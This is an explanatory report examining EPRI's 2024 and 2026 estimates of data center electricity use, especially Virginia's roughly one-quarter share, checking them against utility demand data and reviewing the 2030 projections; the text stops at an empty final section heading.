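# EPRI's "Powering Intelligence" report and data centers' share of Virginia's electricity

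## What the report is and why Virginia stands out in it

In May 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit energy research organization, published *Powering Intelligence*, a 34-page study of the electricity that artificial intelligence (AI) and data centers use in the United States. Data centers are buildings full of computers that store, process and send data for services such as websites, video streaming and, increasingly, AI. EPRI estimated that in 2023 they used about 4% of the country's electricity and 25.59% of Virginia's. It calculated the Virginia figure from public market data and federal statistics, not from meter readings.

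Virginia's data centers used more electricity than any other state's and accounted for a larger share of their state's total electricity use. The amounts below are in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of energy.

| State | Data center electricity, 2023 (TWh) | Share of the state's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 33.9 | 25.6% |
| Texas | 21.8 | 4.6% |
| California | 9.3 | 3.7% |
| Oregon | 6.4 | 11.4% |
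| Nebraska | 4.0 | 11.7% |
| North Dakota | 3.9 | 15.4% |

North Dakota's share is high mainly because the state uses little electricity overall, whereas Virginia's data centers use a large amount in absolute terms. They used about 50% more electricity than Texas's data centers, even though Virginia as a whole used less than a third as much as Texas. According to EPRI, Virginia's data centers accounted for 22% of the electricity used by all US data centers in 2023.

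### EPRI and its members

EPRI dates from 1972 and is based in Palo Alto, California. It describes itself as independent, and it works closely with the industry it studies. According to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*, a trade-press profile, hundreds of organizations fund its work, and its members are mostly electric utilities and together represent about 90% of US electric utility revenue. Utilities pay annual funding to take part in its research programs, according to EPRI's *Distribution Area Quick Reference*. Most of the 38 people in EPRI's *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) come from power companies, and one comes from the chip maker NVIDIA.

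Dominion Energy, whose Virginia utility serves most of Northern Virginia's data centers, is a member of EPRI. People at 19 "EPRI member companies", including Dominion, won EPRI's *Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* (2025). Dominion has also funded research that EPRI helps run. In *Climate-Related Lobbying and Trade Associations* (2021), the company described itself as an anchor sponsor of the Low Carbon Resources Initiative, which EPRI launched with GTI, a gas-technology research organization. No Dominion executive sat on EPRI's board in April 2025.

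None of this ties Dominion to the data center study, which lists no sponsor. But EPRI's members sell electricity, and a utility generally stands to earn more if it can justify building more power plants and lines. That is a reason to check the forecasts against other sources, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

The principal investigators were Jordan Aljbour, Tom Wilson and Poorvi Patel, all EPRI staff. Wilson also worked on the 2026 edition, which Blanford, Wilson and colleagues summarized in a three-page brief.

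### Power, energy and peak load

Power is the rate at which a building uses electricity at a given moment. It is usually measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and one GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount of electricity used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh), and one TWh is a million MWh. A data center that draws 100 MW around the clock all year uses 100 × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh, or just under 0.9 TWh.

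New data centers take several years to fill up, and even then their peak demand is typically well below their stated maximum, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). Multiplying the announced megawatts by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, therefore overstates annual energy use, sometimes by a lot.

EPRI equates a new data center of 100 to 1,000 MW with 80,000 to 800,000 average homes, or 1.25 kilowatts per home averaged over the year. *Electric Power in Virginia* (2026), by the Virginia Academy of Science, Engineering, and Medicine, points out that homes draw far more than their average on a very cold morning, so the same gigawatt supplies fewer of them at such times.

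Data centers' share of annual energy differs from their share of peak load, the highest demand in a period, which the grid must be able to meet. The shares differ because servers run day and night, while other customers' demand rises and falls. OK Energy Today (2026) reported in *Data center electricity use on the rise* that the US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, assumes that servers' demand is essentially flat across the hours of the day. Cooling demand is less steady because it depends on the weather.

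EPRI's 25.59% is data centers' share of Virginia's annual electricity use, not of its peak demand. Suppose a state uses 16 GW on average over the year and its data centers draw a constant 4 GW, which is 25% of the annual energy. If a cold snap then pushes the state's demand up to 24 GW, with all of the increase coming from homes and offices, the data centers still draw 4 GW, but their share at that hour falls to 17%.

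### Why the data centers are in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia, the part of the state nearest Washington, D.C., is the largest data center market in the world. It has 13% of reported operating capacity worldwide and 25% of the capacity in the Americas, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's research and audit body. JLARC attributes this concentration to a strong fiber-optic network, cheap and reliable power, available land, nearby major national customers, and a state tax incentive. EPRI lists only the network and the nearby federal agencies.

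Since 2010, a tax exemption has let data centers and their tenants buy servers, cooling equipment and generators without paying Virginia's sales tax. About 90% of the industry uses it, and it saved them $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Companies told JLARC that the exemption matters when they choose a site, but most of the states that compete with Virginia offer something similar, so it can hardly explain the cluster alone.

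Virginia's total electricity demand was essentially flat from 2006 to 2020 because efficiency gains offset population growth. JLARC names data centers as a substantial cause of the rise since then. According to S&P Global (2024), Dominion's chief executive, Robert Blue, told investors in 2024 that the company had connected 94 data centers with over 4 GW of capacity in roughly five years. A single data center had historically needed 30 MW or more, but by 2024 Dominion was getting requests for 60 to 90 MW or more per building, and for campuses of 300 MW up to several gigawatts.

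Dominion Energy Virginia ("Dominion") is the state's largest electric utility. Electric cooperatives, which are not-for-profit and owned by their customers, serve other parts of Virginia and also supply data centers. The State Corporation Commission (SCC) regulates the retail rates and service of Virginia's utilities. PJM coordinates the movement of wholesale power across all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and Virginia law requires Dominion to be a member (Dominion Energy, *Meeting Virginia's Energy Needs*, 2021).

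These bodies cover different areas. EPRI's one-quarter share is for the whole state, including cooperatives. Dominion's transmission network serves some of those cooperatives and extends into North Carolina and West Virginia, according to Dominion Energy's *Meeting Summary Modeling Meeting 2*. The data center share for Dominion can therefore differ from the share for Virginia even if both are correct.

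### The national findings

EPRI estimated that US data centers used 152 TWh of electricity in 2023, an average of two data sets that differed. Fifteen states accounted for about 80% of the total (EPRI's table adds up to 83%), with Virginia and Texas using the most.

EPRI projected data centers' electricity use in 2030 under four scenarios, with annual growth of 3.7%, 5%, 10% or 15%. The lowest rate came from a forecast of the industry's financial growth that the data firm Statista issued before ChatGPT's release. The highest came from an expert assessment that EPRI commissioned, and it combines rapid AI adoption with limited efficiency gains. Data centers would use 196 to 404 TWh in 2030, which is 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity if all other use grows by 1% a year. EPRI applied the same national growth rates to every state, which put data centers' share of Virginia's electricity at 29% to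 46%.

The range is wide because past trends support both low and high forecasts. Data center consumption grew in the 2000s as the internet spread. It then stayed roughly level for most of the 2010s, despite enormous growth in computing, because machines became more efficient and large cloud facilities replaced small company server rooms. From around 2018 the efficiency gains slowed and consumption began to climb again. Someone who expected a repeat of the 2010s would have picked the low scenario.

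So far the high end of the 2024 range looks more accurate. In February 2026 EPRI raised its range for data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 to between 9% and 17%, so the new range starts about where the old one ended. It attributed the change mainly to a surge in projects announced or under construction. A small part of the increase may come from including cryptocurrency mining, which the 2024 figures left out. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) also supports a higher estimate, using a separate model based on planned shipments of computing equipment instead of construction plans. It projects a share of 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

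EPRI also made three recommendations. The first was to make data centers more efficient and more flexible, for instance by moving computing work to hours or places where power is plentiful. The standard yardstick of efficiency is power usage effectiveness: a data center's total energy divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. The US average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.6 and then stuck there. (EPRI also states that computing equipment typically takes 40% to 50% of a data center's energy. An average of 1.6 implies about 62%, so the two figures don't fit together, probably because they come from different sources.)

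EPRI's second recommendation was closer coordination between developers and utilities. The most concrete proposal here was to have backup generators, which mostly sit idle, run on cleaner fuels and support the grid when supplies are tight. The third recommendation was better forecasting. A developer can build and connect a data center in two or three years, while new transmission lines take four or more, so utilities have to commit money before they know which projects will be built. Several developers may request power for the same project, and a developer may inquire in several places about a single project.

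JLARC concluded that the first of these would have only a marginal effect on data centers' energy demand in Virginia, though the state could push them towards efficiency and towards programs that cut demand when the grid is under strain.

### How much of it is AI

EPRI estimated in 2024 that AI used only 10% to 20% of data center electricity, although the report's subtitle names AI first. In February 2026, EPRI raised the estimate to 15% to 25%. The rest went to ordinary computing such as cloud storage, business software, websites and streaming.

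Those are national figures, and EPRI gave none for Virginia. If the state matched the national mix, AI used between 2.6% and 5.1% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, and other data center computing used another 20 to 23 percentage points. AI is very unlikely to have dominated data center consumption in Virginia. To make up half of it, the state would have needed more than 55% of the country's AI computing, even if AI's national share of data center consumption was 20%, EPRI's upper estimate. Virginia had 22% of the country's data center consumption overall. There is also no obvious reason for AI to concentrate in Virginia. Training, the process of building a model from data, doesn't have to happen near customers, and Blanford and colleagues see large training centers going to states such as Ohio, Indiana and Louisiana, where power and land are easier to get.

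So most of the quarter of Virginia's electricity that data centers used did not go to AI. But AI is a large part of why EPRI forecasts that data centers will use more electricity, and the main reason it is so unsure how much more.

The report's best-known figure is 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT request, about ten times the 0.3 watt-hours of a traditional Google search. EPRI took the figure from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule*, and it was an outsider's estimate, not a measurement. In the press release for the report, EPRI (2024) dropped the word "estimated" and stated that AI queries need approximately ten times the electricity of ordinary searches.

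Figures the companies themselves have since published are about a tenth of that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, and in August 2025 Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. Both are roughly equal to the old figure for a search. But Google's figure covers only text prompts, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours calls a model many times. A lower figure per request also doesn't change EPRI's estimate of 25.59% for Virginia, because EPRI didn't calculate it by counting requests.

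## How EPRI estimated a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and how well it holds up

EPRI's estimate of 25.59% was probably close to correct, if slightly high. Demand figures from the utilities that serve Virginia's data centers imply a share of about 24% to 25% in 2023. EPRI's method is harder to defend, because EPRI published too little of the calculation for anyone to repeat it.

### What the May 2024 table contains

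EPRI put the electricity use of Virginia's data centers at 33,851,122 MWh. If that is 25.59% of the state's total, the total must be about 132.3 million MWh, which EPRI doesn't state. Below its table, EPRI cites market reports by two real-estate firms, CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield, and the *Electric Power Annual* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The firms track data center capacity and EIA tracks electricity sales, so EPRI presumably used the firms' data for the data center figure and EIA's for the state total.

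EPRI surveyed its sources as of November 2023, so the 132.3 TWh is probably an earlier year's total or an estimate rather than the final 2023 figure. If the true total were 5 TWh higher, data centers' share would still be 24.7%. A large error in the share would have to come from the estimate of how much electricity data centers used.

EPRI doesn't explain how it turned megawatts of capacity into megawatt-hours of energy, but it seems to have taken a number of megawatts for each state and assumed that the data centers drew that much power all year. Maryland's entry in the table is 96,360 MWh, which is exactly 11 MW times the 8,760 hours in a year, and Indiana's is exactly twice that. The entries for many other states, including New Jersey and Pennsylvania, are also whole multiples of 8,760.

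Virginia's entry fits a variant of the pattern, though it isn't a whole multiple. Divided by 8,760, it is exactly one third of 11,592.85 MW, as it would be if EPRI had averaged three megawatt figures. The entries for Texas, California, Illinois, Oregon and Arizona also fit this variant, to the nearest megawatt-hour. The averaging is an inference from the arithmetic, which doesn't show which three figures EPRI would have used.

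If the inference is right, the method overestimates energy use by assuming that data centers constantly draw their rated power. But rated capacity often covers only the computing equipment, in which case the method also leaves out the energy used for cooling, which lowers the estimate.

The market reports can also miss a large part of the industry. In a presentation on its forecasts, Dominion Energy (2023) noted that reports such as CBRE's exclude facilities that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large cloud companies own directly. EPRI gave Northern Virginia's 2022 inventory as 2,060 MW, which would use only 18 TWh even at full power all year, so EPRI must have used larger figures from elsewhere to reach 33.9 TWh.

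### The October 2024 method

EPRI's follow-up paper, *Powering Data Centers* (October 2024), gives a fuller account of a new calculation. EPRI took each state's nominal capacity, the rated power of its data centers' computing equipment, from Baxtel, a database of more than 2,500 US facilities, and from Cushman & Wakefield, which covers only the main markets. Where the two differed, EPRI used the higher figure, which for Virginia was Cushman & Wakefield's.

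It then multiplied the capacity by a capacity factor of between 70% and 90% and by the hours in the year:

energy = nominal capacity × capacity factor × 8,760 hours

The capacity factor here is the average power of the whole data center, including cooling, divided by the rated power of the computing equipment alone. At a capacity factor of 75%, the servers in a building with a power usage effectiveness of 1.5 therefore run at 50% of their rating on average, rather than 75%.

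EPRI chose each state's factor partly based on how fast its data centers were growing, since electricity use lags behind new capacity. It didn't publish Virginia's factor, and the estimate depends heavily on it. For example, with 5,000 MW of nominal capacity, a factor of 70% gives 30.7 TWh and a factor of 90% gives 39.4 TWh, or 23% and 30% of a 132.3 TWh total.

The October paper estimated that data centers used "nearly a quarter" of Virginia's electricity in 2023, slightly below the May report's figure. The two estimates aren't independent, since both rely on Cushman & Wakefield. The October paper counts cryptocurrency mining, which the May report excludes, so its estimate would be even lower without the electricity Virginia's miners used.

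### Testing the estimate against utility data

EPRI's estimate of 33.9 TWh implies that Virginia's data centers drew 3.86 GW on average in 2023. But in a footnote to the October paper, EPRI put peak metered demand from data centers in Dominion's territory at around 3.1 GW that year. Even if those data centers had run at that peak every hour of the year, they would have used only 27 TWh. Either data centers elsewhere in Virginia used a lot of electricity, or EPRI's estimate was far too high.

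The 3.1 GW comes from slides that Stan Blackwell, who runs Dominion's data center practice, presented to a PJM forecasting committee on June 26, 2023, according to PJM's *Minutes* (2023). The exact number is 3,127 MW, which Dominion Energy marked as a projection for 2023, so it was not yet a metered result, as EPRI's footnote implies. The projection was nearly right. Blackwell (2025) gave the actual figure for 2023 as 3,183 MW in *Data Center Forecasting*.

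More importantly, the slides cover only Dominion's service territory. The largest omission is the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC), which serves parts of Loudoun and Prince William counties and sends PJM a separate forecast. Data centers on its network peaked at 808 MW in July 2023, according to NOVEC (2023). According to Dominion Energy's *Data Center Demand Forecasting Process*, two smaller cooperatives, Mecklenburg and Rappahannock, expected 218 MW and 10 MW of data center demand in 2024. Their 2023 demand was probably no higher.

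Converting these peaks to annual energy requires a load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Blackwell put it at approximately 90% for the industry in Dominion's territory. In *Rapid Growth of Large Data Center Loads*, Jones (2024) reported that NOVEC's data centers also have a "very high load factor" but didn't give a number. The table applies 90% to all four utilities.

| Utility | Data center peak, 2023 (MW) | Implied energy (TWh) |
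|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 3,183 | 25.1 |
| NOVEC | 808 | 6.4 |
| Mecklenburg and Rappahannock | 0 to 228 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Total | 3,991 to 4,219 | 31.5 to 33.3 |

The total is 23.8% to 25.1% of 132.3 TWh. On these numbers, cooperatives account for about three-quarters to nine-tenths of the gap between EPRI's average and Dominion's. EPRI may have overestimated by the remaining 0.6 to 2.4 TWh, or that electricity may have gone to data centers missing from the table, such as those on other utilities' networks and server rooms inside office buildings.

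The load factor is the weakest input. Lowering it by five percentage points takes up to 1.8 TWh off the total, or about 1.4 points off the share, so a load factor of 80% would put the share at 21% to 22%. Dominion's 3,183 MW figure is billing demand, the measure it uses to charge customers. The sum of customers' billing demands can slightly exceed their combined peak because they don't all peak at the same time. Dominion also counts cryptocurrency miners as data center customers, so a strict comparison with the May report would need a slightly lower total.

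The same utility data cast doubt on EPRI's capacity factors. EPRI compared Dominion's metered peak with about 5 GW of nominal capacity in Dominion's territory. Applying a factor of 70% to 90% to that capacity gives an average of 3.5 to 4.5 GW, which is higher than the metered peak. With a load factor of 90%, the actual ratio of average power to capacity was about 57%.

Part of the mismatch comes from two meanings of capacity. The 5 GW in Dominion's slides is the "ultimate capacity" of sites it has connected, including space that customers have yet to fill, while market reports try to count what is operating. Utilities' contracts also leave room for growth. In July 2023, NOVEC's data centers had contracted for 1,675 megavolt-amperes (a unit roughly comparable to megawatts), and their peak was about 48% of that. By July 2025, Dominion had connected sites with 9.8 GW under contract, but their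 combined peak that year was 4 GW, according to Blackwell (2026).

PJM (2024) used the same 70% to 90% range to convert the capacity that data centers request into demand. But PJM was estimating the demand of finished projects, and it assumed that they would take at least three or four years to reach that level. EPRI used the range to estimate average power in a year of rapid construction. Its Virginia estimate was still close to the utilities' figures, which suggests that it started from a capacity well below what the utilities had contracted to supply.

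### Growth in electricity sales

EPRI also checked its estimate against EIA's sales data. It calculated that Virginia's data centers used about 15 TWh more in 2023 than in 2020, and found that the state's commercial electricity use had risen by a similar amount. EIA's commercial category includes data centers as well as offices and shops, so a large rise in data center use should show up there.

This is useful evidence, but it tests the growth and not the level, so an estimate that was 5 TWh too high in both years would pass. The test also isn't fully independent, because EPRI checked its state capacity factors against the same sales data. And the pandemic emptied many offices in 2020, the starting year, so some of the later rise may reflect people going back to work.

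The utility figures support the 15 TWh more directly. Dominion's data center demand rose from 1,808 MW in 2020 to 3,183 MW in 2023, and NOVEC's rose from 298 MW to 808 MW. The combined increase is 1,885 MW, or 14.9 TWh a year at a load factor of 90%.

EPRI estimated a different load factor for new data centers, roughly 60%. It compared 15 TWh of growth with a rise of roughly 3 GW in both the peak and the minimum load in Dominion's part of the grid in recent years. Its estimate probably differs because the 15 TWh and the 3 GW cover different periods. Demand from Dominion's and NOVEC's data centers grew by 1.9 GW between 2020 and 2023, and dividing 15 TWh by that growth gives a load factor of about 90%.

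More recent sales data also fit EPRI's estimate. Virginia's commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). Texas was the only other state with similar or greater growth. EIA attributed Virginia's increase largely to data centers, and also to electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings.

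Over the same six years, the peak demand of Dominion's data centers grew from 1,421 MW to about 4,000 MW. NOVEC's grew from 243 MW to 1,387 MW, according to NOVEC and its later update, NOVEC (2025). At a load factor of 90%, the combined growth adds about 29 TWh a year, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in commercial sales. Other commercial customers must therefore have used about as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019.

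A 2023 estimate also goes out of date quickly. By the same arithmetic, data centers served by Dominion and NOVEC alone used about 42 TWh in 2025. If other customers' use had changed little from what EPRI's 2023 figures imply, data centers' share of Virginia's electricity had reached roughly 30%.

The two utilities' data centers made up a smaller share of peak demand. EIA reported a summer peak of 23,905 MW in 2025 for PJM's Dominion zone, which includes NOVEC. The data centers would account for about 23% of that peak if they all reached their own peaks in the same hour.

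### JLARC's 5,050 megawatts

JLARC wrote in December 2024 that Virginia's data centers "use approximately 5,050 megawatts of power". This doesn't contradict EPRI's average of 3,860 MW for an earlier year, because JLARC took its number from forecasts of 2024 peak load that the utilities had made in August 2023.

JLARC's figure combines four utilities' forecasts. Dominion forecast 3,824 MW for its own territory, NOVEC 1,000 MW, Mecklenburg 218 MW and Rappahannock 10 MW, for a total of 5,052 MW. NOVEC's data centers slightly exceeded their forecast, reaching 1,050 MW in July 2024. Dominion's fell short. Blackwell gave their actual 2024 demand as 3,584 MW on one slide and 3,514 MW on another. If Mecklenburg and Rappahannock met their forecasts, the real peak was about 4,800 to 4,900 MW, so JLARC's figure was only 3% to 5% too high.

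The forecast of 5,050 MW is for peak demand, which would use 44 TWh if sustained all year. If average demand was 90% of the peak, the forecast corresponds to about 40 TWh in 2024, and the later figures to about 38 TWh. Either is plausible after EPRI's estimate of 33.9 TWh for 2023, given how fast the industry was growing.

### Virginia's share and Dominion's share

Data centers' share of Virginia's electricity is easy to confuse with their share of Dominion's sales, because both have been near a quarter. Dominion Energy reported that data centers accounted for 21% of its normalized sales in 2022. If sales to data centers then grew in line with their peak demand and sales to everyone else stayed the same, the share would have been about 23% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. These are extrapolations, and the 2025 figure uses Dominion's forecast for that year.

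Only the statewide share includes the cooperatives. Data centers use a far larger share of the electricity at one of them, NOVEC, than at Dominion. They used 59% of NOVEC's energy in the first seven months of 2023 and 69% in the year to July 2025. Including NOVEC raises the statewide share, but including parts of Virginia with few data centers lowers it.

Under retail choice, Virginia lets some large customers buy their electricity from a third party while still receiving it over Dominion Energy's wires. Dominion includes these customers in its demand forecasts but not in its sales forecasts, because it doesn't sell them the energy. A data center that switches to another supplier therefore lowers the data center share of Dominion's sales, even though it uses as much of Virginia's electricity as before.

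## How the 2030 projections for Virginia were made and revised

In May 2024 EPRI projected that data centers would use 29% to 46% of Virginia's electricity in 2030. In February 2026 it raised the range to 39% to 57%. Developers had announced many more projects, but EPRI had also changed its method. In 2024 it applied national growth rates to every state, and it now counts the projects that developers are building or planning in each one.

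### The May 2024 calculation

EPRI started from data centers' electricity use in 2023, let it grow at a fixed rate for seven years, and assumed that all other electricity use would grow by 1% a year. As a formula:

share in 2030 = D(1 + g)⁷ / [D(1 + g)⁷ + R(1.01)⁷]

Virginia's data centers used 33.85 TWh of electricity in 2023, and all other use came to 98.43 TWh. If data centers' use grows 10% a year, it reaches 66.0 TWh in 2030, while other use rises to 105.5 TWh. The data center share is then 66.0 / 171.5, or 38.5%. The shares for the other three growth rates are calculated the same way.

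| Scenario | Annual growth | Source of the rate | Virginia data centers, 2030 (TWh) | Share of Virginia's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | Statista's financial forecast | 43.7 | 29.3% |
| Moderate | 5% | Expert assessment | 47.6 | 31.1% |
| High | 10% | McKinsey estimate and expert assessment | 66.0 | 38.5% |
| Higher | 15% | Expert assessment | 89.9 | 46.0% |

The mean of the four shares is 36%, which EPRI also reported. In the executive summary, EPRI rounded the highest share, 46%, up to "almost 50%", so anyone who read only the summary saw a figure four points too high.

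EPRI commissioned the expert assessments. They probably came from interviews that the research firm PreScouter did for EPRI in 2023, which EPRI lists among its sources. The consulting firm McKinsey's estimate supported only the 10% rate. The lowest rate is the hardest to justify because it relied on Statista's forecast of the industry's financial growth, and revenue and electricity use don't necessarily rise together.

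The projected shares depend much more on data centers' growth rate than on the other inputs. If all other electricity use stayed flat instead of growing by 1% a year, each share would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. If data centers used 31.5 TWh in 2023, the low end of what the utilities' figures imply, the shares would range from 27% to 44%.

### One growth rate for every state

EPRI applied national growth rates to each state, so Virginia's data centers account for 22% of US data center electricity use in 2030 in all four scenarios, the same share as in 2023. EPRI acknowledged that growth was unlikely to be so even across states, and that its state projections left out the regional growth rates implied by utilities' recent long-term plans. The projections also leave out local obstacles, although the same report lists transmission, community pushback and regulatory scrutiny among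 Virginia's challenges.

The method applied a growth rate to each state's existing data center load, so it could not account for new clusters and worked worst for states where the industry was just arriving. EPRI estimated that data centers used 0.19% of Indiana's electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use at most 0.48% in 2030. In 2026, EPRI listed Indiana among the states where the 2030 share could exceed 20%.

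The method suited Virginia better because the state already had a large data center industry. The early evidence favors the highest growth rate, 15% a year. After two years at that rate, the formula gives a share of 30.8% in 2025. Data centers used about 31% of Virginia's electricity that year, according to the energy podcast host Shah (2026) in *Data Centers Use 31% of Virginia’s Electricity*. That is already above the low scenario's share for 2030 and about equal to the moderate scenario's.

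### The October 2024 scenarios

In October 2024, EPRI replaced the four outside growth rates with three of its own, which averaged 6%, 12% and 18% a year from 2023 to 2030. It assumed that the industry's recent growth would slow by a different amount in each scenario. In the low scenario, demand for AI services levels off or engineers find much more efficient hardware or algorithms. In the high scenario, more companies enter the AI market and demand grows faster than efficiency. Under these rates, data centers would use 5% to 11% of US electricity in 2030.

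EPRI estimated growth for the whole country, then divided it among the states according to their recent growth trends. This method was more realistic than a uniform rate, but it still assumed that growth would stay in established and emerging markets. EPRI again left out local transmission limits.

The new rule probably didn't raise Virginia's share much. Electricity use by the state's data centers grew by about 15 TWh between 2020 and 2023. That was about 17% of the 90 TWh of growth that EPRI estimated for the whole country, less than Virginia's 22% share of total use. If Virginia continued to account for 17% of the growth, its data centers would use roughly 30% to 46% of the state's electricity in 2030. That is almost the same range as in May, even though the highest national growth rate had risen from 15% to 18%. The range is a rough reconstruction, because EPRI charted each state's use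 in terawatt-hours but didn't state a 2030 share for Virginia.

### Counting projects in the 2026 edition

For the new edition, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, used state-level data on data centers in operation, under construction and announced. The three scenarios differ in how many of the unfinished projects are running by 2030. EPRI gave these fractions in its FAQ:

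| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | 100% | 30% | 17% |

The revised method projects more growth for a state with many projects than for a state with few, which fixes the main weakness of the May 2024 method. Its weak point is that the completion fractions are assumptions. The gap between the low and high scenarios comes mostly from projects that developers have planned but not started building.

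In the revised projection, data centers would use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity in 2030. That is about 67 to 140 TWh if the state's other electricity use grows by 1% a year, as in the May 2024 calculation. The low scenario is about the same as the 10% growth scenario of May 2024. In the high scenario, data centers alone would use more electricity than the whole state did in 2023.

Virginia's recent growth points to somewhere between the two. The combined peak demand of the data centers served by Dominion and NOVEC grew by about 16% a year from 2023 to 2025. If their electricity use kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 90 TWh in 2030, or 46% of the state's total. To reach 57%, it would have to grow by about 27% a year from 2025.

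Virginia's share of US data center electricity would also fall, from 22% in 2023 to about 18% in 2030, on the same assumption about other electricity use. Part of the drop is because the 2026 edition counts cryptocurrency mining and the May 2024 report didn't. With mining included, data centers in Texas would use about as much electricity as those in Virginia, according to the industry website Energy Central. Developers are also moving to other states. EPRI listed seven besides Virginia where data centers could use more than 20% of the state's electricity by 2030: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

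### 39% to 57%, or 41% to 59%

EPRI has published two ranges from the same study for data centers' share of Virginia's electricity in 2030. Its FAQ gives 41% to 59%, and the brief by Blanford and colleagues gives 39% to 57%.

The higher range seems to be the older one. It appeared at 7 a.m. on February 26, 2026, the day EPRI released the study, in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026). The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, gave the range as 39% to 57% in its account of the release. EPRI most likely prepared the FAQ and briefed reporters before it settled the final numbers, and then never corrected the FAQ.

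EPRI doesn't appear to have explained the change. Both ends of the projected range fell by two percentage points, which would happen if EPRI had cut its estimate of Virginia's data center use by about 8% in every scenario or raised its estimate of all other use by about 9%. A correction to one of Virginia's inputs would therefore explain the change, but because the percentages are rounded, other explanations also fit.

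This report uses 39% to 57% as the projected range for data centers' share of Virginia's electricity in 2030, because the study's own brief uses it. The difference from the alternative range is small compared with the 18 points between the low and high scenarios.

### What "about 60% higher" compares

EPRI described the new national projections as about 60% higher than its 2024 estimates, which is wrong if "2024" means the May report. The May range for US data centers in 2030 was 196 to 404 TWh. The new range is 380 to 790 TWh, an increase of 94% at the low end and 96% at the high end.

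The October scenarios fit much better. EPRI showed their 2030 totals only in a chart, but they can be estimated from the growth rates. Data centers used about 152 to 160 TWh in 2023, based on either the May estimate or 4% of US electricity demand. Growth of 6% a year would raise that to about 230 to 240 TWh by 2030, and growth of 18% a year would raise it to about 485 to 510 TWh.

| Earlier scenarios | 2030 range (TWh) | Increase at the low end | Increase at the high end |
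|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 196 to 404 | 94% | 96% |
| October 2024 | 230–240 to 485–510 | 58% to 65% | 55% to 63% |

A later chart also appears to use the October projections. In *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, EPRI vice president Scott (2026) plotted the new projections beside an older set marked "EPRI (2024)" with low, medium and high scenarios. The October paper used those names, while the May report had four scenarios called low, moderate, high and higher. The October paper is also the fairer comparison with the 2026 edition because both include cryptocurrency mining.

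The 60% almost certainly refers to October. This is hard to see because the brief by EPRI's Blanford and colleagues links to the May report when it mentions the 2024 projections, and the increase from the May report is much larger than 60%.

The figure also doesn't apply to data centers' share of Virginia's electricity, which can't grow in proportion to their use because that use is also part of the total. Between the May 2024 report and the 2026 edition, the low end of the 2030 projections for Virginia rose by about a third and the high end by about a quarter.

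### Why EPRI calls them scenarios

EPRI described its October 2024 projections as "what-if" scenarios and warned readers not to take them as predictions. The 2026 edition gives a range instead of a single forecast because nobody knows how many announced projects developers will build, how fast the new buildings will fill up, or how AI use and efficiency will change. Its projections stop at 2030 because developers have already announced much of what could open by then and chip makers' plans cover the next three to five years, but growth after 2030 will depend mostly on projects that don't exist yet.

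The largest of these unknowns is how much of the planned construction will be completed. "There's a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed," EPRI's Wilson told Marshall. Marshall also reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 might be delayed or never built. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that by September 2026, local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies.

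Developers' requests to utilities are an even poorer guide to future demand. In October 2024 EPRI treated projections based on such requests as upper limits, because many of the requests are duplicates or speculative. American Electric Power, a utility group that serves parts of Virginia and ten other states, had requests for 190 GW of new demand, according to S&P Global. Customers had made financial commitments for only 24 GW by 2030.

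Data centers that do get built can still use much less power than their developers announced. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects about 25% of the power planned for data centers above 100 MW to be in use. By that standard, EPRI's high scenario looks optimistic, since it includes every project in advanced planning. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because EPRI also counts existing data centers and smaller new ones.

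EPRI's projections allow for data centers using less electricity than they would at full capacity. The 2026 edition projects that US data centers will have a nominal capacity of 56 to 132 GW in 2030, according to EPRI's brief. Running at that level all year, they would use about 490 to 1,160 TWh. EPRI projects that they will use 380 to 790 TWh, which is 77% of the full-capacity figure in the low scenario and 68% in the high one.

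Those percentages are still well above the 2024 figure of about 53%, which comes from the midpoints of EPRI's ranges for that year, 35 to 44 GW of nominal capacity and 177 to 192 TWh of electricity. EPRI's projections therefore imply that data centers will draw a larger share of their rated power in 2030 than in 2024. That could happen, since many of the buildings open in 2024 were new and still filling up, although in the high scenario many buildings would again be new in 2030. If the ratio stayed at 53%, the capacity projected for 2030 would use only about 260 to 620 TWh.

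Some of this electricity may not come from the grid. EPRI counted all the electricity data centers use, including any from their own power plants. According to the research firm Cleanview, whose study Marshall cited, a third of planned US data centers are meant to have generation on their own side of the meter. If many of those in Virginia do, data centers could use 39% to 57% of the state's electricity but a smaller share of what its utilities supply.

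## How the figures entered the disputes over Dominion and the grid

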